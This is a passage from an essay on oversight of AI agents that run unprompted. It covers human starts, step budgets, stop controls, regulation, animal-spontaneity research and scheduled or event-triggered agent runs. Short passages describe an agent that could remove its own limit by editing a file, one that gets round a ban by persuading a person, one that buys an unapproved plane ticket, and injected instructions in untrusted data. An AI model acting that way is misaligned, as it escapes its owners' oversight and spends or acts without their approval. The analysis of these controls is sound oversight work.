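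The economic pressure Branwen describes also applies to limits. An owner loses something when a cap stops a useful run, and so has a reason to raise the cap. Anthropic's guide orders its types of loop by what the user hands over: first the checking, then the decision to stop, then the trigger, and finally the prompt. In the last type, each task ends when it meets its goal, but the routine continues until someone turns it off.

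The limit also has to be somewhere the agent can't change it. If a coding agent has permission to edit the file that sets the limit, it can remove the limit.

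## The view that a human start is a safeguard whatever the system is called

Caps on turns or spending take effect only after a run has begun. Some people also want a person to start every run, whether the system is called a tool or an agent. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues saw no clear line between agents and systems such as GPT-4, and thought that many or all of their safety practices would apply under other definitions of "agent". They also assumed a human start, since they defined the user as the party that initiates an agent and gives it its goals.

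### Four things a human start can provide

Suppose that a bookkeeper uses an AI assistant to pay her company's suppliers, and that it runs only when she asks. This can protect the company in four ways:

- Attention: she thinks about the payments just before they go out, and may notice that a supplier has sent the same invoice twice.
- Volume: she can make only so many requests in a day.
- Responsibility: the record of each run shows who asked for it.
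- Shutdown by doing nothing: if she falls ill or leaves the company, the payments stop without anyone having to switch the assistant off.

One keypress supplies all four safeguards, but a company can keep some and lose others. If the bookkeeper stores an instruction to pay all invoices every Friday, her name is still in the record and the schedule limits the assistant to one run a week, but nobody looks at the invoices on Friday and the payments continue after she has left. If anyone in the office can press a "pay" button instead, someone is present each time, but the company may not know who.

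### Stopping by default and running by default

A system stops by default if it continues only while a person keeps acting, and runs by default if it continues until a person stops it. Some industrial machines are a strict example of stopping by default, because they move only while a worker holds down a button.

Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes the opposite design. An always-on agent, like an agent with a heartbeat, keeps waking to do work, and "the cycle repeats indefinitely". It is inactive most of the time, as a chatbot is, but its next run starts without anyone doing anything. The fact that a system is idle between runs therefore doesn't show that it stops by default.

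Claude Code offers both arrangements. Scheduled tasks stop firing when the user closes the terminal window, but if the user moves the session to the background, its loops keep running. If the user is viewing a background session while its loop waits for the next round, pressing Ctrl+C twice closes the view but leaves the loop running. According to Anthropic, the user has to press Esc first to stop the loop. Ctrl+C means "stop" in many terminal programs, so a user could easily leave believing that the loop had ended.

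If people forget about an assistant that stops by default, invoices go unpaid and a supplier soon complains, whereas one that runs by default keeps paying, and perhaps nobody complains. This difference is the main argument for stopping by default, but it doesn't hold for every job. Shavit and colleagues mention a malfunctioning agent that is still helping in a life-threatening emergency, where switching it off could do more harm than good.

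Not starting a run also avoids the half-finished work that stopping one midway can leave. If the bookkeeper makes no request on Monday, there is nothing to clear up. In another of their examples, someone shuts down an agent that has sent two of the five invitations to a meeting. They suggest that the agent should prepare for this in advance, for instance with a script that would warn the two invitees that the meeting may not happen.

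### Forty starts a day

If a person starts a system *k* times a day and each run can take at most *m* steps, the daily total is at most *k* × *m*. A person who starts 40 runs with a cap of 200 steps each allows

40 × 200 = 8,000

steps a day. As long as the runs don't overlap, no more than 200 steps happen in a row without a person doing something. A loop that takes a step every five seconds gets through 86,400 / 5 = 17,280 steps a day, and it has no last day.

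The daily totals differ by only a factor of about two, but the gap becomes much larger when people are away, even if they start one last run before leaving.

| | In a day | From 5 p.m. Friday to 9 a.m. Monday, with nobody there | In the year after the owner leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 human starts a day, 200 steps each | At most 8,000 | At most 200 | At most 200 |
| One loop, a step every five seconds | 17,280 | 46,080 | 6.3 million |

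The bound depends on both the number of starts and the cap on steps per run. Without a cap on steps, 40 starts could involve any amount of activity, and a cap of 20,000 would still let a single run last almost 28 hours at the loop's speed. Steps that other agents take on the system's behalf must also count. The bound measures activity rather than harm, since a single step is enough to pay a fraudulent invoice.

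### What OpenAI's white paper proposed

When Shavit and colleagues wrote their white paper, GPT-4 could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. They offered their practices as a starting point that would not fully deal with the risks of even the systems of that time. One suggestion comes close to requiring a human start. To prevent agents from running unsupervised for longer than anyone intended, the company operating an agent could make it "time out" at intervals, so that it stops by default and resumes only after a person reviews and reauthorizes it.

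Other proposals offer some of the same protection without requiring a human to start the system. Each agent could carry an identifier that links it to its user, and a bank could demand the identifier before dealing with the agent. Users should always be able to shut down an agent, along with any other agents it has started. Some shutdowns could be automatic, for example after a rush of new jobs from unknown accounts, much as stock exchanges halt trading after a sharp fall in prices.

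### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has since put human oversight into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that sifts job applications. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people can effectively oversee such a system while it is in use. They must be able to monitor it, override or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. *EU AI Act human oversight*, a guide to the law, treats halting in a safe state as a different engineering problem from stopping execution. Stopping execution partway can leave a task half done, as with the half-sent invitations.

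Article 14 does not require a person to start the system. A system with a stop button runs by default, until someone presses the button. The article's rule on remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people from a distance by features such as their faces, is closer to stopping by default. The organization using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law.

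None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for one group of high-risk systems, which includes remote biometric identification. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, they apply from August 2, 2028. The regulation cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

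According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's draft guidelines specify that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system counts as high-risk. By the same reasoning, a program that sifts job applications would still be high-risk even if an employee started each run.

### Permissions, owners and expiry dates

Regulators in 2026 focused more on what an agent may do than on who starts it. On May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released joint guidance with the National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The news site CyberScoop reports that the agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions, and want system designers, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. They also recommend that the credentials an agent uses to access other systems be short-lived.

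An agent with a short-lived key loses its access when the key expires, unless the key is renewed. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines* warns that a key can remain valid for hours after a company has withdrawn the permission behind it. With a one-hour key, an agent that takes a step every five seconds could take up to 720 more steps after permission is withdrawn. If software renews the key automatically, the agent can keep running when people do nothing.

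Claude Code limits a session to 50 scheduled tasks, and recurring tasks expire after seven days. A user who wants to keep one going has to create it again, which amounts to a human start once a week.

The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, has focused on responsibility. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), it suggested in October that organizations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. In *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, Malcolm (2026), one of the regulator's directors, promised guidance for spring 2027. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that the UK's financial regulator holds firms and their senior managers responsible for compliance and expects firms to understand how autonomous their systems are. These measures identify someone to hold responsible for a run that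 nobody requested, but a registered owner's name doesn't show what started the run.

### Why a human start may protect less than it seems

People who approve the same thing every day may stop reading it. Shavit and colleagues worried that hurried approvals would become a "rubber stamp", and raised the idea of minimum review times. Mondaq's *Keeping AI Agents From Going Rogue* reports that Rob Price, co-founder of a multi-agent software company, told a London conference that supervisors lose focus, skip alerts and rubber-stamp outputs. That is his opinion, but psychologists were already studying automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, in the 1990s, and Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a critique of the Act, draws on that research and favors a proposal to make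 institutions justify their use of AI and submit it to democratic review.

This objection applies less to starts than to step-by-step approvals, because there are far fewer starts. Approving all 8,000 steps at ten seconds each would take more than 22 hours a day. Spending a full minute on each of the 40 starts would take 40 minutes.

Paying attention when starting a system does little good if the person can't judge what they are starting. Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn't Go Where Humans Cannot See* argues that people already can't oversee the most advanced agents, because of the agents' speed, the amount of data they handle and their dealings with unknown outside systems. The essay presents no measurements, and it accepts that mistakes by a mailbox agent can usually be corrected. The bookkeeper can still judge what she is starting when the request is narrow, such as paying 12 listed invoices,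 even if she couldn't follow the steps, but not when it is as open as "make my company profitable".

Starting a system also gives a person less control over what it does when the run is long. In ITPro's example, someone asks an agent why sales have dropped. The agent chooses an analysis, writes and runs database queries, and perhaps fetches market data from another company's system. The person approved the question but not the individual steps. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. Although the user started the run for a clear purpose, the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

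Pressure for speed may remove the human start altogether. Branwen expected this because of the economics of waiting, and Shavit and colleagues add the effect of competition. In their hypothetical example, a software company that suspects a rival of using coding agents without supervision may feel pressed to do the same. All the companies could end up with serious security flaws in their code, although each would have preferred to go slower. There is real demand for agents that start unasked. Anthropic, which sells the models behind such agents, says customers have begun asking how to build always-on agents into their products. If companies would rather go slower but can't do so alone without falling behind, a rule that binds all of them is more likely to work than voluntary restraint.

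### Requiring a start for some actions

Defenders can answer much of this by requiring a human start only for certain kinds of action instead of for every call. The bookkeeper's assistant could read invoices and prepare payments as they arrive, then stop until she clicks to start another run that sends the money. If a day's 8,000 steps include 20 payments and she spends two minutes on each, the approvals take 40 minutes. She also decides at a better moment, when she can see the amount and the recipient. A rule requiring approval for large purchases would have let the cheesecake agent search for ingredients all evening but stopped it from buying the plane ticket.

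Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* describes a paper in which a forum of four UK regulators calls for clear thresholds for when machines must defer to people. The article also criticizes contracts that forbid suppliers from using any agentic AI, because such a ban covers even an internal scheduling tool that never touches the customer's data. A rule requiring a person to start every run would be too broad for the same reason. Anthropic sets a narrower rule for Claude Code's built-in maintenance loop. The model can look for bugs unasked, but it may push code to a shared repository or delete something only to continue work that the conversation has already authorized.

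The classes are hard to define because harm can come from a combination of permitted actions. ITPro describes an agent with permission to read customer records and a separate permission to write to a marketing platform. When it moves data from one to the other, it uses the data in a way nobody approved. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent could also get around a ban by persuading someone by email to take the forbidden action. In *Does Your AI Need a Boss*, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues advise companies to test periodically whether agents with significant authority defer to human approval, including under adversarial conditions.

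The classes can also go out of date. Legal 500's *Meta’s Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) notes that an update that adds a new action or reduces human oversight can change an agent's legal position, even if its overall purpose stays the same. A retailer might be happy to let an agent check an order's status but want to assess a feature that requests refunds separately.

### What a budget, a stop control or a log could supply instead

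If nobody starts each run, other controls can do part of the work.

| | Attention | Limit on volume | Responsible person | Shutdown by doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time budget | Only when it runs out | Yes | No | Yes, if only a person can renew it |
| Stop control | Only if someone is already watching | Only once someone uses it | No | No |
| Activity log | Afterward, if someone reads it | No | Yes, if it records the originator | No |

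When people are away, the best substitute for a human start is a step budget that only a person can renew. A loop with a budget of 8,000 steps can take no more steps in total than 40 human-started runs of 200 steps each. However, it can take all 8,000 in a row, which at one step every five seconds means about 11 hours without anyone looking.

None of these controls makes anyone think before a payment goes out. A log comes closest to replacing that thought when people can undo the actions it records. Shavit and colleagues recommend giving users a record of an agent's actions because it covers far more of them than approvals can, without slowing the system much. They add that actions people review only afterward should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. If the assistant pays an invoice twice, the log helps the bookkeeper only if she reads it while she can still get the money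 back.

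## Is acting unprompted a real property? What animal behavior shows

Biologists have also disagreed about whether anything acts unprompted. For much of the 20th century, many of them treated behavior as a series of responses to stimuli. If an animal seemed to act unprompted, they assumed that the observer had missed the stimulus. Others thought that nervous systems also produce behavior from within. They could test this by keeping an animal's surroundings constant and seeing whether it still acted. Their view didn't require an uncaused start, which Strawson's regress rules out for people and programs alike.

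### Walking without feeling the legs

Charles Sherrington, the leading authority on reflexes, explained walking as a chain of them, in which each leg movement produces sensations that set off the next. If so, an animal that feels nothing from its legs shouldn't be able to step.

Thomas Graham Brown, who worked in Sherrington's laboratory in Liverpool, published a test of this in 1911. He cut the nerve roots that carry sensation from a cat's hind legs, then cut the spinal cord (Calabrese and Marder, 2026, *Blue plaque review series*). The muscles that bend and straighten the ankle still contracted in turn, almost exactly as they did in cats with those nerve roots intact. Graham Brown concluded that the spinal cord produced the rhythm and that sensation only adjusts each step to the ground. He proposed that two groups of neurons generate the rhythm, one for bending and one for straightening.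 According to *Preclinical evidence supporting the clinical development of central pattern generator-modulating therapies*, the active group silences the other until the active group tires, and then the other takes over.

Cutting the spinal cord triggered the stepping, but the cord itself produced the pattern that followed. The biologist T. H. Huxley had earlier compared this sort of behavior to a music box, in which pressing one key produces a whole tune. A coding agent that works for an hour after one request is similar.

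Most of Graham Brown's contemporaries ignored the result. Opinion changed after 1961, when Donald Wilson showed that locusts could keep beating their wings in rhythm without any sensory feedback from the wings, as long as wind blew on their heads. Sherrington may still have been partly right. In the simulations reported in *Operation regimes of spinal circuits controlling locomotion*, an intact cat needs feedback from its legs to walk slowly, but at 0.4 meters per second or more its spinal cord can generate the rhythm, given enough drive from the brain.

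The psychologist B. F. Skinner made a similar division for behavior in general. According to UTEP's *B.F. Skinner*, he argued in the 1930s that stimuli elicit some behavior, as food makes a dog salivate, while the animal emits the rest. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 35*, he says that emitted behavior occurs "in the absence of any stimulation with which it may be specifically correlated". He later said, in the foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12*, that such a response "simply occurred" and was not inside the animal beforehand, just as the light from a hot filament was not already in the filament.

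Skinner's definition leaves room for a stimulus that nobody has found. To answer that doubt, an experimenter has to control what reaches the animal.

### Flies in a white drum

*Predictable or Not* describes an experiment in which the biologist Seymour Benzer put fruit flies at one end of a tube and a light at the other. He separated the flies that ran to the light from those that stayed, then tested each group again. The same percentage of each group ran to the light. Suppose 70 out of 100 flies run the first time. In the second test, about 49 of those 70 and 21 of the other 30 would run. If the flies had fixed preferences, all 70 would run again and the other 30 would stay. The light affects how likely a fly is to run, but doesn't determine whether a particular fly runs on a given trial.

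In *Order in Spontaneous Behavior* (2007), Maye, Hsieh and colleagues removed light as a cue. They glued each fly to a small hook inside a blank, evenly lit white drum and measured its attempts to turn. Nothing the fly did changed what it saw. The 13 flies in this group each flew for 30 minutes and made at least 300 sharp turns. A second group of 13 saw a black stripe and a third group of 13 saw a uniform pattern, both of which moved when the flies tried to turn.

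So the flies turned without a visual cue. Maye and colleagues wanted to know whether the timing was merely random. If turns happen independently at a constant average rate, the chance that a gap lasts longer than *t* is

e^(−*t*/τ),

where τ is the average gap. With an average gap of six seconds, only about one gap in 22,000 would last more than a minute. The flies' long gaps were more common than this formula allows. A process whose rate also varies at random could produce enough long gaps, but it didn't reproduce their order. When Maye and colleagues shuffled each fly's gaps, they lost a structure that the original sequence had, which suggests that the timing of a turn depended partly on earlier turns. A forecasting method also worked better when it allowed for nonlinear effects, which can make tiny differences in a system's state grow into large ones.

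Maye and colleagues concluded that noise could not be the only source of the turns, and that the fly's brain contains an "initiator". Such a mechanism could follow fixed rules and still be impossible to predict in practice. The evidence that flies turn without a cue is better than the evidence for this mechanism, because ruling out several random processes doesn't rule out all of them, and the team's computer model never fully matched the flies. They could tune it to turn like a fly or to show the nonlinear signature, but not to do both. *Approximations of algorithmic and structural complexity validate cognitive-behavioral experimental results* applied other measures to the same experiment and also classed the behavior as low in randomness, but it did not test new flies.

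### Noise that crosses a threshold

In the 1980s, the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet asked volunteers to watch a fast clock, make a movement whenever they liked, and report when they first felt the urge to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow change in voltage that often begins a second or more before a movement. It began at least about 300 milliseconds before the reported urge. Many people took this to mean that the brain decides to move before the person knows it.

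Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered another explanation. Let *x* be the level of activity in the part of the brain that prepares the movement. In each small time step Δ*t*, it changes by

Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *c*ξ√Δ*t*.

Here *I* is a constant push toward moving, which comes from having agreed to do the task. The leak *k* pulls *x* back down, ξ is a random number drawn at each step, and *c* sets the size of the noise. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold. Schurger and colleagues set *c* at 0.1 and found that *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298 best fitted their volunteers' waiting times.

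With no noise, *x* would stop rising when the push and the leak balance, at

*I* / *k* = 0.11 / 0.5 = 0.22.

This is below the threshold, so the person would never move. With noise, *x* fluctuates around 0.22 with a standard deviation of *c*/√(2*k*) = 0.1. The threshold is less than one standard deviation away, so *x* soon reaches it. If the push were zero, *x* would fluctuate around zero, the threshold would be three standard deviations away, and movements would be far rarer. The push makes a movement likely within seconds, but its exact timing depends on the noise.

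The model also explains the slow buildup. Researchers see the readiness potential by lining up many recordings at the moment of movement and averaging them. Each of these recordings ends with *x* reaching the threshold, so the average has to rise toward it. The average leaves out similar rises at other times that fade without a movement. With the values that fitted the waiting times, the model matched the averaged voltage of 14 volunteers (r² = 0.96).

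On this account, the brain commits itself only when *x* reaches the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the button press, so the early part of the buildup is not a decision. On average, the volunteers reported feeling the urge 152 milliseconds before the press, so Libet's gap largely disappears.

Schurger and colleagues tested the idea by interrupting 13 volunteers with clicks at unpredictable times and asking them to press the button at once. If *x* is always fluctuating, people should respond fastest when it is already near the threshold. The fastest third of responses did follow a slow change in voltage that began well before the click, although nobody could have been preparing for it. This is stronger evidence than the fit to the average, because it concerns moments when people weren't about to move. Even so, Schurger and colleagues claimed only that the readiness potential could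 reflect spontaneous activity.

Later work suggests that random noise alone does not drive brain activity to the threshold for action, though the idea of a threshold has held up better. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, compared people who chose when to skip a wait with people who skipped on instruction. Before the chosen skips, brain activity became more alike from one trial to the next, as if a consistent process were preparing the action. The accumulator model could reproduce this only with the added assumption that noise decreases before the action. *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* could predict, three to five seconds in advance, when a mouse would pull a lever for water, and found more structure in the brain activity than random fluctuations would produce. Schurger (2018),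 in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, explored a version of the model in which the noise at one moment resembles the noise just before it, as it does in real brains.

The volunteers in these experiments were also acting on request. Experimenters had told them to press a button and let them choose only when. In Castelfranchi's terms, they had freedom over timing but no motive of their own.

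### When a rat gives up waiting

An animal that gives up waiting for a reward comes closer to acting for its own reasons. In 2014, neuroscientists in Lisbon reported training 37 thirsty rats to wait with their noses in a small port. After 0.4 seconds, a tone signaled that the rat could leave and collect a little water. If it waited for a second tone, which came after a random delay, it usually got four times as much. *Neural mechanisms underlying the temporal organization of naturalistic animal behavior* calls this the rodent version of the marshmallow task, in which children can eat one treat now or wait for a bigger reward.

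The rats waited for the later tone in about a third of trials. In 59%, they left between the tones without a cue, after widely varying waits. Among 385 neurons recorded in eight of the rats, 27 became steadily more or less active until they reached a fixed level just before the rat left. The rat left sooner when this activity changed faster. Another 64 neurons were active at various points during the wait, and their activity predicted how long the rat would stay. These results fit an accumulator with a threshold and suggest that the 64 neurons supply its input.

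The researchers had to add a lot of noise to their model to match the rats' behavior. Some of the variation came from the rats' posture and small movements, and some from what had happened in earlier trials. Noise in such a model partly represents causes that nobody has measured yet, and the researchers did not conclude that the brain itself generates it.

Recordings also can't show which brain area controls the wait. *The Role of Striatum in Controlling Waiting during Reactive and Self-Timed Behaviors* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found similar activity in the motor cortex and in part of the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, while rats waited to release a lever. But only damage to the striatum on both sides of the brain caused a lasting tendency to release the lever too early.

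### Spontaneity as a trait

In *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* (2010), Björn Brembs, who worked on the fly experiment, rejects free will as a metaphysical idea but keeps the term for brains' evolved capacity to produce this kind of behavior. An unpredictable animal is harder for predators and competitors to exploit, and it can find food that an animal with fixed responses would miss. It can still respond reliably when it needs to.

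House flies show why both abilities help. A male chasing a female copies her turns only about 30 milliseconds later, which requires fast, reliable responses. If her turns were predictable, he could intercept her. Maye and colleagues also found that the flies surrounded by a uniform pattern spaced their turns in nearly the way that mathematicians have shown is best for finding scarce, scattered food. This spacing could plausibly be an evolved search strategy, but each fly was glued to a hook and may have been trying to escape.

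### A definition that a random timer meets

These experiments support a modest definition: behavior is spontaneous if current input doesn't determine when it happens. Anyone can test for this by holding the input constant. The definition is also easy to apply to machines.

| | Does current input determine the timing? | What the action serves |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, the temperature | The owner's setting |
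| Chat model | Yes, the request | The request |
| Program that prints "hello" at random times | No | Nothing |
| Coding agent that sets the time of its own next run | Not entirely | The user's instruction |
| Rat that gives up waiting | No | Thirst |

Whether an AI system acts unprompted depends on what counts as part of the system. If it is only the model, every call is current input, so the timing of its activity is never spontaneous. If the scaffold is included, an assistant woken by a heartbeat timer meets the definition, because the timer is part of the system.

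The turns of Maye's flies were highly stereotyped, and only their timing varied. A chat model is almost the reverse, because a request fixes when it replies but not the exact content of the reply.

The "hello" program needs only a random number generator to print at times nobody can predict. If it has a 1 in 3,600 chance of printing each second, it prints about once an hour. It has no goal and can do no harm. A programmer could also put Schurger's equation in a scaffold that calls a model each time *x* reaches 0.298. The calls would come at much the same intervals as the volunteers' button presses, but the model would be no more purposeful or dangerous than before.

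People may still find unprompted activity unsettling. In *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (*American Scientist*, 1957), Skinner recalled a time when anyone who saw something move without an obvious push or pull "could be pretty sure it was alive". That was a reasonable guess in a world of animals, because animals that act spontaneously usually have needs.

The rats in Lisbon had limited access to water, so they were worse off if they waited too long. Current AI assistants have no similar need. A model between runs uses up nothing it must replace, and it is no worse off if the next run never comes. A programmer could add a number that falls over time and have the agent act to restore it. That number would drive the agent's behavior as thirst drives the rat's, but it would be a need only by analogy, because letting it reach zero would have only the consequences the programmer had arranged.

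Exploration is a closer match. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* describes robots that explore by following a fixed internal rule. The rule has no random element, but the robots' behavior still varies, and an observer can't work out where the variation comes from. This shows that a machine can explore the way Maye and colleagues suspected flies do, but it doesn't show that flies work this way.

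Among language-model agents, Szeider's loops and GenericAgent come closest to acting unprompted like the flies in the white drum, which had no instructions. But Szeider prompted the agents to explore, and GenericAgent's developers built in its routines.

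## Who starts a run that a schedule or an event sets off?

Most AI assistants that run without being prompted are following a standing instruction. The person who stored it authorized a kind of run but didn't choose any particular one. How much control that person keeps depends on what determines when a run starts, and on whether the model then judges for itself if anything needs doing.

### Timers, webhooks and rules

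The simplest trigger is a timer. Many systems store the schedule as a cron expression, which has five fields for the minute, hour, day of the month, month and day of the week. For example, `0 9 * * 1-5` means 9:00 from Monday to Friday. A scheduling program compares its stored tasks with the clock and starts whatever is due. According to Anthropic, the scheduler in a Claude Code session checks for due tasks every second.

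Events often arrive by webhook, a message that one program sends to another program's web address when something happens. The alternative is polling, in which a program repeatedly checks for changes. A program that polls every ten minutes makes 144 checks a day even if nothing changes, and can detect a change up to ten minutes late.

A condition-action rule limits which events start a run. It has the same form as the labels on Harel's arrows, event [condition] / action. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, programmers propose changes by opening pull requests. One of Anthropic's examples starts a review when a pull request targets a project's main branch and comes from a branch with "auth-provider" in its name, so that changes to the login code get a closer look. Programmers have used such rules for decades, usually to run a fixed script. Here the action sends a prompt to a model, so whoever writes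 the rule knows when the run will happen but not which steps it will take.

An agent can wait for events without running continuously. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, a guide for developers using its hosting service, describes an agent that "exists continuously but runs intermittently". Between runs, the agent consists of a name, an address and some records in a database. A web request, a new browser connection, a call from another program, a stored alarm or an email can wake it. The platform then loads the records, passes the event to the agent, and puts it back to sleep after about two idle minutes. The agent loses anything held only in working memory, including ordinary countdown timers, but keeps schedules stored in the database. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, about 100 are running at any moment.

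Cloudflare's main example is an agent that manages a project for weeks or months. Whenever it starts, its code schedules a deadline check for every morning and a progress check for every 30 minutes. These checks wake the agent 49 times a day without a request from anyone on the team.

Anthropic warns that two events arriving together may start competing runs if each calls the agent directly, and that a crash may lose an event. It recommends an inbox, which is a stored list where every source adds its events and a worker program takes them off. The email that sets off a run may therefore have been on the list for some time before the run begins.

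### Claude Code's scheduled tasks

Claude Code's cloud tasks, formerly called routines, can run with nobody at the keyboard. Each task consists of a stored prompt and the code repositories and connected services that the run may use. A schedule, a call to the task's own web address, or an event on GitHub can trigger a run, and one task can use all three. For example, a code review might run every night, after each release, and whenever someone opens a pull request. Anthropic rejects schedules more frequent than once an hour.

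Text from several sources can reach the model during a run, and Anthropic gives each source different authority.

| Text | Who supplies it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Stored prompt | The task's owner, in advance | Assigns the work but can't approve an action |
| Text sent with a call to the task | Anyone who has the task's secret key | Nothing, unless the stored prompt tells the model to use it |
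| Answer to a permission request | The owner, during the run | Approves or refuses the action |

A monitoring tool, for example, can send an error report when it calls the task. The software wraps the report in a block that labels it as untrusted data and tells the model to ignore any instructions inside it, unless the stored prompt says otherwise. Someone who stole the key could start runs but couldn't simply replace the task's instructions. The label is also text, though, so it protects the task only if the model follows it.

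Under the rule that a stored prompt is not live user input, an owner also can't use the prompt to approve actions in advance. A prompt that reads "Tidy up the old branches. I approve everything" assigns the work, but its second sentence doesn't count as approval when the run reaches an action that needs it.

A person doesn't necessarily approve those actions. Runs on Anthropic's servers normally begin in "auto mode", in which a separate model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for the owner. In some cases, such as when the separate model has blocked it repeatedly, a run stops for a human answer and waits until someone opens it.

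When a task runs in "Accept edits" mode, what the model may do depends on what started the run. If the schedule or the owner's "Run now" button started it, the model can usually publish a new web page, visible only to the owner, without asking. If a web call or a GitHub event started it, the model has to ask first. Anthropic's documentation gives no reason for the difference, but a likely one is that the owner chose the timing in the first two cases, while an outsider may have chosen it in the others.

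If a task reviews every new pull request on a public project, a stranger can start a run by opening one. The stranger is then the originator, because opening the pull request was the last human act that led to the run. The run's comments still appear under the task owner's name. The same person authorizes and originates a scheduled 7 o'clock summary, but different people can authorize and originate an event-triggered run, so a log needs to record both. Anthropic limits how many runs GitHub events can start in an hour and drops any events above the cap.

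Unattended runs can also fail without the owner noticing. A task's history labels a run "Succeeded" when the session ends without a reported failure, even if the model couldn't do the work. An owner who reads only the labels might believe for weeks that a broken task was working. If the owner's GitHub connection expires, though, the task skips its runs and turns off after 72 hours.

### Wake-ups that the model chooses

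A user who starts one of Claude Code's self-paced loops by typing one line authorizes anywhere from 24 to 1,440 short rounds a day, or 168 to about 10,000 in the week before the loop expires. The range is this wide because the model can choose a delay of one minute to one hour between rounds.

Anthropic's loop prints each delay the model chooses and the reason for it, and the next wake-up appears in a task list, where the user can cancel it. The model may also start a background script that passes it each new line of output from, say, a long test. The next step then begins when new output arrives instead of when a delay runs out, so the model has set up its own event trigger.

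A task on a fixed schedule may start at a minute that nobody chose. Claude Code delays most recurring tasks in a session by up to half the time between runs, with a maximum of 30 minutes, so that they don't all call Anthropic's servers at once. An hourly task set to run on the hour could therefore start at half past every hour. This delay only spreads the load and isn't a sign of initiative.

OpenClaw's heartbeat seemed closer to initiative because its default prompt was broad and the model could decide that nothing needed attention. In the April 2026 version, OpenClaw put this stored prompt where a user's message would normally go, but other parts of the software still distinguished heartbeats from a person's messages. For example, a conversation expired after a set time without a real message, and heartbeats didn't reset the timer.

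By November, OpenClaw had retired the heartbeat as a separate mechanism. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes an upgrade that turns each heartbeat into an ordinary scheduled job with its own prompt, timetable and history. First-time setup creates one job, "Proactive check", which usually runs every 30 minutes and stays deleted if the user removes it. The upgrade also removed a filter for duplicate alerts, so users may now receive the same update repeatedly.

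That OpenClaw could make this change suggests that the heartbeat was always just a schedule with a prompt vague enough to leave most decisions to the model. The user decides how vague the prompt is. A job skips its run if the user has given it an empty checklist, but runs if there is no checklist.

OpenAI moved ChatGPT toward explicit requests. Its Pulse feature researched subjects once a day, drawing them from a user's past chats, memory and feedback, and OpenAI describes the results as arriving "proactively" the next day. In June 2026, Financial Express reported that scheduled tasks were replacing Pulse, which would disappear within 14 days. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by SQ Magazine that it had learned that proactive features work best when they are personalized, lead to action and are "steerable by the user".

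People who miss Pulse can ask ChatGPT for daily suggestions based on their chats and emails. The morning digest might look much the same, but the user has now asked for it and can reword or delete the request. OpenAI limits the number of active tasks, from three on the free plan to 15 on Pro and Enterprise. According to Financial Express, tasks that run for a long time without user interaction may pause until the user reactivates them, which is close to stopping by default.

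The Financial Express reporter also asked ChatGPT to watch for changes in European AI rules and send a notification only if a new law or draft appeared. ChatGPT replied that there were none and that no action was required. This may have been its response when the reporter set up the task. But if it came from a later check, it was the message the reporter had asked not to receive.

### When an interruption is worth it

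A system needs a way to decide when interrupting the user is worthwhile. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) sets out a rule for this and illustrates it with LookOut, a program for Microsoft's Outlook email software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. It had learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and began filling in an appointment.

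Horvitz's rule is to act only when acting has a higher expected value for the user than not acting. If *p* is the probability that the user wants the help, the expected value of acting is

*p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted),

where u is the value of each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The same formula with "don't act" gives the value of doing nothing. Let *B* be how much the user gains from the action when it is wanted, and *C* how much the user loses from it when it isn't. The two expected values are then equal when

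*p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*),

and the program should act if *p* is higher than this.

To take invented numbers, suppose LookOut estimates a 60% chance that a user alone at a desk wants the calendar. If the user does want it, opening it is worth 1 and leaving the user to open it is worth 0.4, so *B* is 0.6. If not, doing nothing is worth 1 and an unnecessary window is worth 0.8, so *C* is 0.2. The threshold is *C* / (*B* + *C*) = 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. LookOut should open the calendar because 60% is above that threshold.

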